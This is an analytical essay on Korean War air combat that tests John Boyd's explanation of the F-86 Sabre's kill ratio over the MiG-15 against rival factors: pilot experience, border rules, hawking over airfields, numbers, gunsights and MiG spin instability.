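In March 1953 the Far East Air Forces compared pilots who had destroyed MiGs with pilots who had not. Taylor reports that 66% of the successful pilots were over 28, while 67% of those without a victory were under 25. The unsuccessful pilots had flown an average of four missions in the Second World War. Taylor gives an average of 118 for the successful pilots, which is probably a misprint. Jabara had flown 168 missions in that war, but McConnell had flown only as a navigator in bombers, and Manuel Fernandez, third among the aces, had seen no combat.

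The age gap is only limited evidence that older pilots flew better, because they usually led and the leader did the shooting. Taylor notes that a pilot's position in the formation affected his chances. Boyd had no victories, but he was a wingman in his mid-twenties, so his record is almost no evidence of how well he could fly.

A small group of pilots also scored a large share of the victories. Thirty-eight aces scored 305.5 of the 810 claimed by Sabres, or 38%. According to Time magazine, these men were 5% of the Air Force fighter pilots who saw combat, which implies about 760 pilots with an average of roughly one victory each. If the victories had been distributed among them at random, about four pilots would have reached the five needed to become an ace. Luck therefore can't explain 38 aces, but differences in opportunity might explain many of them. Some pilots led more often, flew in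 busier months, or crossed the Yalu to look for MiGs. And if the 760 include fighter-bomber pilots, many of them rarely had a chance to shoot at a MiG.

The Air Force psychologist E. Paul Torrance spent six months comparing 31 aces with 62 less successful pilots. According to National Security Journal, he identified four traits common to the aces: aggressiveness, extreme self-confidence, devotion to flying and a willingness to take risks. The article adds that aces process information fast, which would fit Boyd's theory, but does not list this among Torrance's findings. It is also unclear whether the traits came before the victories, since shooting down five MiGs would make most pilots more confident.

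Millikam and Frick asked whether pilots improve with combat. Their best evidence came from the analyst H. Weiss, who had studied French, American and German pilots of the First World War and a German fighter wing of the Second. He counted "decisive" combats, in which a pilot either died or scored a victory. The risk of death fell by a factor of about twenty over the first five such combats and settled at around 2% after ten.

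Weiss doubted that anyone could learn so much in five fights and thought the weaker pilots had died first. Millikam and Frick suspected that both learning and selection were at work, but called the evidence inconclusive, partly because the enemy's skill could also change. The distinction may not matter much for Korea, because replacing an entire division sends home the pilots who have learned or survived and puts new ones into their most dangerous fights all at once.

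Weiss also built a model that bears on Boyd's claim that skill could not explain the ratio. In the model, two kinds of pilots, Hawks and Doves, fly identical aircraft. A Hawk always shoots down a Dove and has an even chance against another Hawk, while two Doves do each other no harm. Suppose one side has only Hawks, and Hawks make up a tenth of the other side's replacements. The first side loses aircraft only in fights between Hawks, which each side is equally likely to lose, so it loses one aircraft for every Hawk it shoots down. Over time, the mixed side loses Hawks and Doves in the proportions in which they arrive. A tenth of its losses are therefore Hawks, and the exchange ratio is 10:1.

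Most Sabre pilots were not Hawks, and the model assumes the effect of skill instead of measuring it. But it produces the number that puzzled Boyd without any difference between the aircraft, including their canopies and controls. To rule out pilot skill as the explanation, Boyd needed evidence of how large the skill gap was.

Boyd dismissed the training explanation in his interview of 28 January 1977, but neither he nor anyone else had an objective measure of pilot skill. That same month, RAND published *The peacetime evaluation of the pilot skill factor in air-to-air combat* (1977), which documents an attempt to develop one. *An Air Combat Effectiveness Study (ACES) Program*, which drew on the opinions of hundreds of aces, listed 45 factors that might predict success in combat and found that the military's selection tests adequately covered only ten.

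### The Navy's retraining in Vietnam

The Vietnam War offers a second test, because the US Navy changed how it trained pilots partway through. American fighters did poorly in the early years. Hammond, whom Robinson quotes, gives an exchange ratio of 2.4:1 from April 1965 to March 1968. In 1969 the Navy set up the course that became known as Top Gun, where crews practiced against different types of aircraft flown by instructors who imitated enemy tactics.

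By the usual account, the Navy's ratio rose to about 12:1 when heavy air fighting resumed in 1972, while the Air Force, which had no equivalent course, stayed near 2:1. Both services flew versions of the same fighter, the F-4 Phantom, so the difference looks more like the effect of practice than of a better canopy or quicker controls.

But the training was not assigned at random. The bombing of North Vietnam had largely stopped for several years in between, which gave both sides time to change their missiles, radar warning and tactics, and the two services flew different missions. Opportunities to score victories also varied. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Missing Aces* points out that all three of the Air Force's Vietnam aces earned the title in 1972, when there was more fighting, although their service had not yet adopted the new training. High ratios are also sensitive to single losses.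 Twenty-four victories for two losses is a ratio of 12:1, and one more loss would reduce it to 8:1.

The Navy's experience persuaded the Air Force to start its own program, Red Flag, in the mid-1970s. Historic Wings (2013) describes its purpose as getting pilots through their "first ten missions" in an exercise, where they could be shot down repeatedly and learn from it. This fits Weiss's curve, in which the early fights are the deadliest. Vietnam supports the view that training can change results a great deal without a new aircraft, but we cannot infer from it how large the effect was in Korea.

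### Is experience just orientation?

A follower of Boyd could answer that orientation depends on experience and training, so the full OODA loop predicts that experienced pilots will succeed.

This reading of the later theory is reasonable, but it abandons Boyd's argument about Korea, which had set training aside as a rival explanation. It also changes what the theory claims. A pilot can have better orientation because he interprets the situation faster or more accurately, and only faster interpretation supports the idea that tempo wins.

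Deciding faster can make a pilot's decisions less accurate. Suppose one pilot makes a decision every four seconds and gets 60% of them right, while another takes five seconds and gets 80% right. Each minute, the faster pilot makes 9 good decisions and 6 bad ones, while the slower pilot makes 9.6 good decisions and 2.4 bad ones. The difference in bad decisions matters because a single one can lose a jet fight.

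In some of the combat stories in Taylor's study, the outcome depended on this kind of judgment. Blesse once damaged a MiG that pulled up and fell into a spin. He followed it down from 15,000 feet, expecting the pilot to recover, and was in position when the MiG leveled out at 1,800 feet and fled toward the Yalu. If he had decided sooner that the fight was over, he would have lost the MiG.

In another fight, on 18 December 1952, a wingman closed to within 500 feet of a skillful MiG pilot and used all his ammunition without aiming far enough ahead. His leader took over, missed with two bursts, and then held his fire until he had the right angle. In both fights the better pilot succeeded by waiting, but the accounts come from the winners, and a few anecdotes cannot settle how most fights went.

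Inexperienced MiG pilots often did behave as Boyd described. Taylor reports that some forgot to drop their external fuel tanks, fired wildly, or ejected for no obvious reason. This looks like panic, but it does not show that an opponent's faster tempo caused it. A pilot with little training may panic as soon as he finds a Sabre behind him, before either pilot has gone through several decision cycles.

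Some MiG pilots who seemed paralyzed may have been choosing to protect themselves rather than their aircraft. Late in the war, many MiG pilots refused to turn when a Sabre attacked. A North Korean defector later explained that turning exposed the cockpit, while flying straight kept the engine and armor plate between the pilot and the bullets.

Experience surely made some pilots faster as well. A pilot who has seen a maneuver twenty times may recognize it at once. Taylor's list of what successful pilots needed includes seeing the enemy first, shooting accurately in a split second, sound judgment, and the ability to work in a team. RAND researchers, including Wickman, asked training experts what makes a fighter pilot experienced. They started from the observation that the formal definition counts flying hours, while different jobs require different kinds of experience.

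To separate the effects of speed and judgment, a researcher would need independent measures of how quickly pilots decided and how good their decisions were, but the records from Korea contain neither. If a follower of Boyd treats every advantage in skill as better orientation, no result from MiG Alley could count against the theory, and the theory amounts to little more than the claim that better pilots tend to win.

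## How much came from the rules, the missions and the numbers?

The orders, missions and numbers of aircraft that Boyd's argument by elimination left out helped the Sabres in some ways and the MiGs in others. The data allow a rough correction for only one of these effects. Sabre pilots shot down many MiGs that were taking off or landing, and excluding those would lower the Sabres' kill ratio from about 5.4:1 to between 5.0:1 and 3.2:1.

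### The border and the fuel gauge

The American ban on crossing into China came before the MiG threat. According to the Air Force History and Museums Program, the commander of the Far East Air Forces issued orders against border violations in July and August 1950. When the MiGs appeared that November, leaders in Washington favored letting pilots chase an attacker across the Yalu, a practice called hot pursuit. But America's allies feared a wider war, and the ban stayed in place.

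A MiG pilot could therefore climb on his own side of the river, cross when he had the height, dive on the Sabres and go home. Taylor writes that in the early months MiG flights seldom made more than two passes before heading back to the border. Seventy-three MiGs shuttled across the Yalu to attack 39 Sabres on 4 September 1952. The border lowered the exchange ratio because MiGs that were losing a fight could escape across it and others could start with an advantage.

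Fuel also limited how many Sabres could patrol together. At first the Sabres saved fuel by cruising into MiG Alley at Mach 0.62, but MiGs could dive through a formation and escape before it accelerated. So the Sabres began entering the area above Mach 0.85, which cut their patrols to twenty minutes. To cover the area for longer, the 4th Fighter-Interceptor Wing sent sixteen aircraft in four flights, five minutes apart. If each flight stayed for its full twenty minutes, the patrol lasted 35 minutes, but all sixteen Sabres were there together for only five.

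Taylor says MiGs often attacked in well-spaced waves to run the Sabres out of fuel, and that some Sabre pilots glided home with empty tanks from as far as fifty miles out. If a Sabre ran out of fuel after a fight and crashed, its unit could reasonably call that an operational loss rather than a combat loss, so the kill ratio probably leaves out some of the losses these tactics caused.

### Where Soviet pilots could not go

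Moscow restricted its pilots too, because a captured Russian would have proved that the Soviet Union was in the war. The Soviet Air Forces set the Yalu and the coast as the boundaries of their fighters' area, and later told the pilots to protect targets up to 75 kilometers inside North Korea. According to the Air Force History and Museums Program, one pilot, Yevgeny Stelmakh, bailed out over UN-held territory in May 1951 and shot himself to avoid capture.

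Damaged Sabres could escape by flying out to sea, because the rules barred MiGs from following them past the coast. Seidov, whom Robinson quotes, is sure that American losses would have risen sharply without this rule, but Robinson gives no count from him. As an illustration, if the rule saved twenty Sabres that MiGs would otherwise have destroyed, the kill ratio without it would have been 4.5:1 instead of 5.4:1. If it saved fifty, the ratio would have been 3.6:1.

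Pilots whose aircraft could not get home could also bail out over the sea and be rescued. Joseph McConnell did so on 12 April 1953, after an attack that unofficial sources credit to Fedorets. He reached the Yellow Sea and bailed out, and a helicopter picked him up within minutes. His Sabre still counted as a loss, but the rescue allowed him to raise his claimed victories from eight to sixteen by the end of the war.

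The limits were not absolute. Americans saw large formations of MiGs near Pyongyang in the winter of 1951–52, and in March 1953 a few flew within miles of the front. Some of the pilots may have been Chinese or North Korean, whose presence was not secret.

### Hawking

The border protected MiGs only as long as American pilots respected it. Robinson writes that in 1952 the pilots could enter Chinese airspace during a pursuit, while Air & Space Forces Magazine says the ban covered even hot pursuit. The most likely explanation is that the written rule never changed, but many pilots believed it had an exception and commanders let them believe it.

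Some commanders did more than that. In October 1952 Robinson Risner led his flight toward the mouth of the Yalu. His commander had authorized a code word that Risner could use to tell his pilots to switch off the equipment that identified them to friendly radar, in case they had to cross the river. Risner chased a MiG between two hangars on a Chinese airfield before he shot it down.

Crossing the border also exposed pilots to friendly fire. According to HistoryNet, James Jabara saw contrails coming south over the border, assumed they came from MiGs and shot down a fellow American, Frailey, whose flight had been hunting on the Chinese side.

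The Air Force rarely punished pilots for crossing into China. Dolphin Overton claimed five MiGs in four days in January 1953, but Swiss observers on their way to the armistice talks saw one of his fights deep inside China. The Air Force sent him home, and according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he was the only pilot ever fully punished for crossing the border. Another pilot from his squadron had gone down more than 100 miles inside Manchuria that week, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that there must be no more violations. But Harold Fischer, an ace with ten victories, was well inside Manchuria in April when the Chinese shot him down and captured him.

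Many of these pilots were hawking, which meant waiting above Chinese airfields to attack MiGs as they took off or landed. The earlier energy calculation shows why this worked. A MiG on its landing approach at 1,000 feet and 150 miles per hour has an energy height of about 1,750 feet, while a Sabre at 20,000 feet and Mach 0.8 has an energy height of about 30,700 feet. Even if the MiG could gain energy at a generous 10,000 feet per minute throughout, it would need almost three minutes to match the Sabre's energy. The MiG climbed better than the Sabre but had no time to use that advantage, and its pilot might be low on fuel with his wheels down.

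According to Seidov, almost half of the 97th and 190th divisions' losses between January and August 1952 occurred during takeoff or landing. A report to Stalin that year gave a similar share, with 23 of the 48 aircraft lost in three months going down over their own airfields. The two statements may describe some of the same losses, so they can't be treated as independent evidence.

It is harder to convert that share into a number of aircraft. War Machines Drawn's *Mikoyan-Gurevich MiG-15bis, Korean war. Part three* (2019), a hobby blog post, says that Sabres shot down 81 MiGs from February to July 1952. The figure is unverified but plausible, because the whole Soviet corps reported losing 172 that year. If 23 in every 48 of the MiGs shot down by Sabres were lost near their airfields, hawking accounts for about 39 of the 81.

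The table subtracts those losses from the 533 MiGs that Soviet and Chinese records attribute to Sabres, then recalculates on the assumption that hawking was just as common elsewhere. It keeps American losses at 98.

| MiG losses left out | MiGs remaining | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 533 | 5.4 |
| 39, from the two Soviet divisions in February to July 1952 | 494 | 5.0 |
| 119, the same share of all Soviet losses in 1952 and 1953 | 414 | 4.2 |
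| 220, adding the same share of Chinese losses after October 1951 | 313 | 3.2 |

The last row is an outer limit, because there is no evidence that the Chinese lost MiGs this way as often as the Soviets did. But the Soviet corps reports that American "hunters" were active over its airfields in 1953, so stopping at the second row probably leaves out too few of these losses.

A proper correction would also leave out Sabres lost while hawking, such as Fischer's. The ratio would then fall only if the Sabres did better over the airfields than elsewhere. That is very likely, since their targets could barely maneuver, but nobody seems to have counted. If seven or more Sabres were lost while shooting down those first 39 MiGs, leaving out both groups would have almost no effect on the ratio or would raise it slightly.

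Hawking also makes it harder to compare pilots. The elite Soviet divisions left in early 1952, so nearly all of these losses fell on the units that Sabres beat by about 9:1. Excluding these losses would lower that ratio to between 5.1:1 and 8.4:1. Some of the replacements' losses that look like poor flying happened because Sabres were waiting above the runway. Napier, whom Robinson quotes, says victories of this kind are "hardly indicative" of how aircraft and pilots compared in combat.

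The MiGs could not do the same to the Sabres. Kimpo and Suwon were far to the south, and Washington had warned that massed air attacks on UN forces would bring attacks on the bases they came from. The only enemy aircraft to do serious damage to Sabres at their bases was a Po-2, a slow wood-and-fabric biplane. It dropped a bomb on Suwon one night in June 1951, destroying one Sabre and damaging eight, none of which count in the exchange ratio.

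### Fighters against bombers

The two sides had different jobs. Sabres went to MiG Alley to shoot down MiGs or keep them away from other American aircraft. The Soviet corps concentrated on intercepting bombers until the end of 1951 and ground-attack planes from 1952. It sent small groups to hold off the Sabres while larger formations went after the bombers or ground-attack planes.

A MiG pilot on such a mission might have to fly past Sabres to reach a bomber, exposing himself to attack from behind. If he succeeded, the Americans lost a bomber, or a fighter-bomber pilot dropped his bombs early and fled. Neither result affected the kill ratio between Sabres and MiGs, but his loss did if a Sabre shot him down on the way. This raised the ratio in the Sabres' favor, although the same orders also gave MiG pilots a reason to avoid Sabres altogether.

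The border made the bombers easier to hit. TIME's *AIR WAR* reported that B-29s attacking the Yalu bridges had to fly long runs parallel to the river, just inside the border down its middle. One run lasted ten minutes.

The Sabre's exchange ratio could be misleading. In the battle over Namsi on 23 October 1951, which the Americans called Black Tuesday, the Sabres came out ahead by that measure but failed to protect the bombers. Eight B-29s attacked an airfield, with 55 straight-winged F-84s flying close to them and 34 Sabres higher up. About 100 MiGs kept the Sabres busy, and about 50, possibly from the same force, attacked the bombers. The Air Force History and Museums Program says three B-29s were shot down and four of the other five made emergency landings. Air & Space Magazine counts six shot down, which may include some of those that made emergency landings. The Sabres claimed two MiGs,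 and the Program's account mentions no Sabre losses.

The Americans lost five B-29s that week, and eight more came back seriously damaged. They had lost six in combat in the whole war until then. The Far East Air Forces had fewer than 100 B-29s assigned to it, too few to keep flying them by day at that rate of loss.

When Napier counts every type of aircraft the MiGs fought, he finds "almost parity" between UN and Soviet fighters, with the UN doing better against the Chinese. The US Air Force's figures do not bring the ratio to parity. It counted 139 aircraft lost in air combat, of which 61 were not Sabres. Adding those 61 to the 98 Sabres gives 159 losses against 543 Soviet and Chinese MiGs, a ratio of 3.4:1 in the UN's favor. Even if Soviet pilots had shot down all 159, the 319 Soviet losses would still make the ratio 2:1.

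Napier could still be right. These figures leave out Navy, Marine and Australian losses, and a fighter-bomber that disappeared over North Korea could easily have been recorded as lost to ground fire. The Air Force lost more than a thousand aircraft to other causes, so such mistakes could be far more numerous here than in the Sabre count. But near parity would require roughly twice as many losses to MiGs as the Air Force acknowledged.

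### How outnumbered were the Sabres?

In mid-1951 the MiGs outnumbered the Sabres in the theater by five to one. Fights were less uneven, at least in these examples from the Air Force History and Museums Program:

| Date | Sabres | MiGs | MiGs per Sabre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 September 1951 | 22 | 40 | 1.8 |
| 9 September 1951 | 28 | 70 | 2.5 |
| 6 August 1952 | 35 | 52 | 1.5 |
| 4 September 1952 | 39 | 73 | 1.9 |
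| 19 May 1953 | 41 | 48 | 1.2 |

A historian chose these fights as worth describing, so they aren't a random sample. Sortie totals also suggest a smaller gap than the inventories do. Sabres flew about 68,000 sorties to gain or keep control of the air, while Soviet, Chinese and North Korean fighters flew about 85,000. Only a third of Soviet daytime sorties led to combat.

American strength grew as well. The number of Sabres in the theater nearly doubled, to 165, when a second wing converted to them in the winter of 1951–52. Two more wings began flying them in early 1953, mostly as fighter-bombers. (Air & Space Forces Magazine says there were never more than 150 in the theater, which is hard to reconcile with these additions.) Being outnumbered probably lowered the Sabre's kill ratio early on, though it also gave each pilot more targets. Robinson writes that the Sabres had numerical superiority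 by the time Boyd arrived. That may have been true of some fights, but the Sabres were still slightly outnumbered on 19 May.

Soviet caution after Stalin's death in March 1953 could have moved the kill ratio in either direction. The corps lost one MiG for every 239 daytime sorties in 1953, compared with one for every 137 in 1952, because fewer sorties led to a fight, not because the fights had become safer. Avoiding combat saved MiGs, but it also gave Soviet pilots fewer chances to shoot down Sabres.

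Height probably mattered more in those last months. In April 1953 the Sabres claimed 27 MiGs out of 372 engaged, or 7%. In June they claimed 77 out of 501, or 15%. The Air Force History and Museums Program suggests that bad weather forced the MiGs to fly lower to reach the fighter-bombers, or that their inexperienced pilots used them badly. The Sabres were able to attack from above in 70 of the 92 encounters in June. Their canopy and controls had not changed since April, but they now often had the height advantage that the MiGs had held for most of the war.

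### The Chinese bought experience

China accepted losses so that more of its pilots could see combat, and it normally withdrew each unit after five to seven engagements. Between November 1951 and May 1952, it rotated 17 MiG regiments through the Manchurian airfields, giving almost 450 pilots some combat experience.

Sending pilots home so early was a poor way to win fights if, as Weiss found, a pilot's first few decisive combats are by far the deadliest for him. A unit engagement is not the same as a decisive combat, since many of the pilots in it would have fired at nobody, but the Chinese were plainly sending pilots home about when they might have started to become dangerous. A smaller group of veterans would probably have lost fewer MiGs for each Sabre shot down. The policy raised that ratio, and it explains part of the difference between elite Soviet units and everyone else.

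Robinson argues that the Chinese were "winning strategically" even as they lost to the Sabres, and China did have a large jet air force by 1953. But the number of jets came from Soviet deliveries, which China would have had without sending its beginners to MiG Alley. To show that the losses were worth it, Robinson would need evidence that the pilots who survived were much better than pilots trained more safely at home.

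### Who succeeded?

An exchange ratio does not measure how much each loss mattered. Taylor reports that Soviet factories were building 200 MiGs a month by the end of 1950. At that rate, they would need less than three months to replace all 543 MiGs that the Soviets and Chinese lost. By contrast, the loss of five B-29s in a week changed how the Americans bombed for the rest of the war.

Both sides achieved part of what they wanted, and this would be true whether the kill ratio was 3:1 or 8:1. The MiGs forced the B-29s to stop flying daytime missions, and the Soviet corps claimed to have saved the main targets it protected from destruction. But the Sabres kept the MiGs mostly in the north, where they could not support Chinese troops at the front. American bombers also stopped the Chinese and North Koreans from building usable jet bases farther south, which would have extended the MiGs' reach.

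The border and the fuel limit held the Sabre's score down, so a defender of Boyd can argue that it would have done even better in a fair fight. Hawking, the bomber missions and Chinese rotation raised the score for reasons that don't require a faster decision cycle. Without a way to measure all these effects, nobody can say what the kill ratio would have been on equal terms.

They also make it hard to infer the MiG pilots' state of mind from their behavior. A pilot who made one pass and withdrew across the Yalu might have been overwhelmed by a faster opponent, or he might have been following orders to protect a bridge and come home.

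## Did the Sabre's canopy, controls and gunsight let its pilots act faster?

The Sabre's equipment probably helped its pilots see an enemy sooner, maneuver better at high speed and shoot more accurately. It is much less certain that they won by completing more decision cycles than the MiG pilots. In Vietnam, where analysts reconstructed the fights in detail, about 80% of the airmen shot down had noticed the attack too late or not at all, so they never made the countermoves that Boyd's theory describes.

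### What the canopy and the tail did

Pilots in Korea searched for the enemy mainly with their eyes. According to CSBA, a pilot who doesn't know where to look is unlikely to notice another aircraft until it is about two nautical miles away, because sharp vision covers a cone only about two degrees wide. A MiG approaching a Sabre from behind, flying 200 miles per hour faster, would close from that distance to a firing range of 1,500 feet in about 36 seconds. A Sabre pilot who looks behind him every ten seconds would have three chances to see it, but he may have none if part of his own aircraft blocks the view.

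The bubble canopy improved those odds. Pearl Harbor Aviation Museum's *North American F-86E Sabre* says, as Boyd did, that the Sabre had the better view. Robinson gives no measured field of view for either cockpit, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

The controls helped at a later stage. To pull into a turn, a pilot pushes the tail down. The F-86A did this with an elevator, a hinged flap along the back of the horizontal tail. At moderate speeds, moving the flap changes the air pressure over the whole tail. Near the speed of sound, a shock wave forms ahead of the hinge. Pressure changes travel at the speed of sound, so changes made by the flap cannot move forward past the shock, and the elevator loses much of its effect.

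The F-86E's whole horizontal tail turned as one piece, so pitch control no longer depended on a flap behind the shock wave. The air loads on such a large surface are too heavy for a pilot's arm, so the system needed powerful hydraulics. MiGFlug's *The Tail That Won MiG Alley* calls the F-86A's elevator "useless" near the speed of sound. That must be an exaggeration, because pilots fought MiGs in the F-86A for months and patrolled above Mach 0.85.

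Hydraulic power also helped at lower speeds. A pilot who moves the controls by muscle alone needs more force as dynamic pressure rises. At Mach 0.8, that pressure is nearly twice as high at 15,000 feet as at 30,000. The Sabre's advantage in control should therefore have grown as a fight moved lower, where the MiG's advantage in climb was also smaller.

The canopy could give a Sabre pilot information earlier, and the tail could make the aircraft respond to him sooner, but none of these features made him decide faster. Boyd's argument holds only if the time saved this way was large compared with the time a pilot takes to understand what he sees and choose a response.

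### The captured MiG

American pilots could test the MiG properly only after the war. No Kum-Sok landed his MiG-15bis at Kimpo on 21 September 1953, and mechanics started taking it apart that afternoon without manuals. According to *The US Failed to Capture a MiG-15* (2026), it was on a transport to Kadena Air Base, on Okinawa, by the next morning. Chuck Yeager and Tom Collins began evaluating it there on 29 September under Major General Albert Boyd (not John Boyd). No's warnings to them about how the aircraft behaved under stress proved accurate.

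The two pilots made 11 flights, according to Air & Space Magazine's *To Snatch a Sabre*. Taylor writes that the evaluators liked the MiG's ability to fly above 50,000 feet, its fast climb, its quick acceleration from low speeds and its short turning radius. This supports the energy comparison, which favored the MiG in climb and acceleration.

The faults they found support Boyd's claims about the view and the controls. The MiG rolled slowly and handled poorly at high speed. Its canopy and windshield did not defrost properly, so the pilot could not always see out. Frost tends to form when cold glass descends into warmer, damper air. MiG pilots usually attacked by diving from a great height, so their view may have been worst during the attack, when they most needed it.

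It is harder to say how much the MiG's slow roll mattered, because Taylor reports that the Sabre rolled faster but gives no roll rates. In the earlier example of two fighters reversing their turns, the Sabre gained a useful advantage if the MiG took a second and a half longer to roll through 130 degrees. If the Sabre needed one second, the MiG would have to roll at only 52 degrees per second to fall that far behind.

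*The MiG-15 and the Kadena connection* (Burrett, 2010) reports that the MiG also gave no warning before it stalled. Its hardest turn was therefore dangerous. In the earlier estimates for 30,000 feet, that turn was 10.3 degrees per second. A careful MiG pilot who used 15% less lift than the maximum would turn at only 8.7 degrees per second, and over five seconds he would fall 8 degrees behind a pilot who flew at the limit. To a Sabre pilot behind him, he might look slow or hesitant even if he had decided instantly.

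The Sabre also had handling flaws. Charles Cleveland told Air & Space Magazine that he pulled too hard on the stick while evading a MiG and briefly went into a spin. He recovered and later became an ace.

The two accounts of the Kadena tests differ. Taylor quotes the evaluators as calling the Sabre "definitely a far superior airplane", while Burrett writes that they judged the two aircraft nearly equal in performance and thought pilot experience mattered most. Both could be true if "performance" means speed, climb and turn, and the verdict Taylor quotes also covers handling and safety. Yeager said the more experienced pilot would win whatever he was flying.

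### Did the newer Sabres do better?

If quick controls won fights, the Sabre's results should have improved when the F-86E introduced the new tail. They did improve over the war as a whole. In the first eight months, when American pilots flew the F-86A, recorded losses give an exchange ratio of 1.4:1. For 1953, Weapons and Warfare's *USAF Sabres Versus Chinese MiGs* lists 84 Chinese and 47 Soviet MiGs lost against 19 Sabres, or 6.9:1. The Soviet corps reported losing 76 MiGs that year, which would raise the ratio to 8.4:1.

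But almost everything else had changed by 1953. The elite Soviet divisions had left, hawking was common, and the Americans had far more Sabres, including 132 fighter-bombers by the armistice. One Chinese division had lost 48 of its original 60 pilots in a year. The ratio would probably have risen even if the F-86E's tail had made no difference.

The Sabres' kill ratio did not obviously improve when the first F-86Es reached Korea in the second half of 1951. *October 6, 1951*, a web page about the ace George Davis, puts the ratio that month at about 2:1 against the Sabres, with some 75 of them facing more than 500 MiGs. The page gives no count to support this figure, and most of the Sabres were probably still F-86As, so it is weak evidence against the F-86E's new tail.

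Davis took command of a squadron that month. By 13 December he had ten victories, according to HistoryNet, and was the first American jet pilot to reach that number. One exceptional pilot could change a squadron's score while its aircraft stayed the same.

The F-86F is a poor test of the controls because it had much the same tail as the F-86E. It mainly added thrust, and later F-86Fs had a new wing leading edge that helped in hard turns. If results improved with the F, energy would be at least as good an explanation as a faster decision cycle.

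A better test would compare F-86As and F-86Es from the same wing in the same months, since their pilots would have met roughly the same opponents. It would also have to separate the effect of the new tail from that of the new gunsight. That may be possible, because the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force says early F-86As had the old gunsight, which implies that some later F-86As had the new sight with the old tail. Neither Robinson nor Taylor reports such a comparison, so the variants show only that the Sabre and its record improved over the same period.

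### The gunsight, the g-suit and the guns

A fighter pilot has to aim where his target will be when the bullets arrive. Suppose a MiG is 1,000 feet ahead, flying at 796 feet per second at an angle of 30 degrees to the Sabre's line of fire. It crosses that line at 398 feet per second. If the bullets take a third of a second to reach it, the Sabre pilot has to aim about 133 feet in front of it, or four times the length of a MiG. This lead grows with distance, so if he thinks the MiG is 25% farther away than it is, he will aim one MiG length too far ahead.

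Early F-86As had the Mark 18 sight, which computed how far ahead of the target to aim. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Sabre Pilot*, the pilot set it to the enemy's wingspan, 33 feet for a MiG-15, and then adjusted the range by hand. Its replacement, the A-1C(M), measured the range by radar, which gave the pilot one less task while aiming and removed a common source of error.

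Robinson reports that many pilots credited the new A-1C(M) gunsight with helping them shoot down MiGs in the last six months of the war, while many others thought it was too complicated and unreliable to be worth its weight. He quotes the historian Steven Fino, who argues that pilots who took the trouble to learn the sight got better results. Fino's *Flying knights or Flying scientists* describes the Air Force's earlier famous pilots as depending on eyesight, finesse and a steady trigger finger. The A-1C(M) was an early step away from relying on those skills.

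Boyd did not praise the gunsight in his briefing. Robinson thinks he was almost certainly one of the skeptics, because he later opposed the complicated radar in the F-15. That is a reasonable guess, but his views on a 1970s radar are limited evidence of what he thought in 1953. Leaving out the gunsight weakened his argument by elimination, because a sight that turns more good positions into victories raises the exchange ratio even if both pilots decide at the same speed.

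American pilots also had g-suits, which squeeze the legs and abdomen to keep blood from draining from the head in a hard turn. According to Robinson, Werrell counts these suits, the gunsight and American flight helmets among the reasons for the Sabre's success. The suits should have mattered more at low altitude. By the earlier estimates, neither jet could pull 5 g at 30,000 feet and Mach 0.8 before its wing stalled. With the same assumptions at 15,000 feet, both could pull more than 8 g, so the pilot might black out before the wing stalled.

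The MiG's slow-firing cannons probably saved many Sabres. Michael Hankins told Smithsonian Magazine that the larger cannon was meant to destroy B-29s. According to a pilot's comparison of the two fighters in Taylor's study, many Sabre pilots admitted that they were alive only because a MiG pilot behind them had aimed badly or his cannon had fired too slowly.

Those Sabre pilots had already lost the contest for position, so by Boyd's account the MiG pilots should have won. They missed, and because the Sabres survived, these fights don't count in the exchange ratio. Nobody knows how many such escapes there were, but if better guns and sights had let the MiGs destroy 50 percent more Sabres, American losses would have risen from 98 to 147 and the ratio would have fallen from 5.4:1 to 3.6:1.

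### The MiGs that fell without a shot

Strawbridge and Kahn found in their 1955 Chicago report that many of the MiGs credited to Sabre pilots went down without a shot. This looks like the best evidence from Korea for Boyd's theory, because panic could explain why the MiG pilots lost control.

The aircraft is another possible cause. At very high speed a MiG-15 could suddenly flip over and enter a spin, which Soviet pilots called *valezhka*. Uneven manufacture may have contributed. Air & Space Magazine traces some performance problems on individual MiGs to slightly mismatched wings, and an aircraft rolls if one wing loses lift before the other.

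Yeager found that the captured MiG became uncontrollable at Mach 0.98, and he nearly crashed in it. A forum post, *mig 15 flight tests*, describes a film of the tests that gives the limit as Mach 0.94. *Valezhka* could start at lower speeds on other aircraft. Walter Boyne, a historian and former Air Force pilot, also describes the MiG as unstable at high speed. American designers faced similar problems. Kajal, in *Flight Test Files*, recounts how American engineers used a Sabre to study why early jets shook and pitched up near the speed of sound.

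A MiG pilot might be unable to recover from a spin. Walker Mahurin, who commanded Sabre units in Korea, said in an interview on *F-86 Sabre jet* that a spinning MiG's wings blocked the airflow over its tail, leaving the pilot without enough control to recover. He said MiG pilots had orders to bail out of a flat spin. A pilot who ejected from an undamaged MiG may therefore have been calmly following orders.

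Robinson's conclusion that *valezhka* probably explains many of the Chicago cases is plausible, but the claim that these losses had nothing to do with OODA loops goes too far. A frightened pilot is more likely to dive too fast or pull too hard, and these mistakes are more dangerous in an aircraft that gives no warning of a stall. The Sabre behind him could therefore cause his death by frightening him into a mistake that the MiG's design made fatal. Still, that would take only one bad decision, which a novice could make as soon as he saw the Sabre, whereas Boyd's theory requires a breakdown that builds over several exchanges.

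If instability was the main cause of the spins, they should have been most common near the MiG's speed limit and should also have happened in training, when no Sabres were present. If Boyd was right, they should have come after several moves and countermoves. Robinson does not say whether Strawbridge and Kahn recorded the speed or length of each fight.

The observed spins are too few to explain much of the ratio. Werrell says 35 of them ended in a crash or a bailout in 1952 and 1953, which is about 5% of the 676 enemy aircraft the Air Force claimed in those years. Subtracting all 35 from the 533 MiGs lost to Sabres lowers the ratio only from 5.4:1 to 5.1:1. The true number of losses to instability was probably higher, because a pilot who fired at a MiG and then saw it spin would naturally have assumed he had shot it down.

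### How many fights lasted long enough?

A faster decision cycle needs time to take effect. In the earlier example, a pilot who needed four seconds per cycle completed one more cycle every 20 seconds than a pilot who needed five. Robin Olds, an American ace of the Second World War who also fought in Vietnam, said that somebody usually dies in the first five seconds of a dogfight.

Many victims have even less time, because they never see their attacker. Watts (1996) collects the evidence in *Doctrine, Technology, and War*. Mark Hubbard, who flew American fighters over northern Europe in the Second World War, estimated that 90% of downed fighter pilots never saw their attacker. Erich Hartmann, the German pilot credited with 352 victories, said the same of 80% of his own victims. Both figures are impressions, and Hartmann could hardly have known what each victim had seen.

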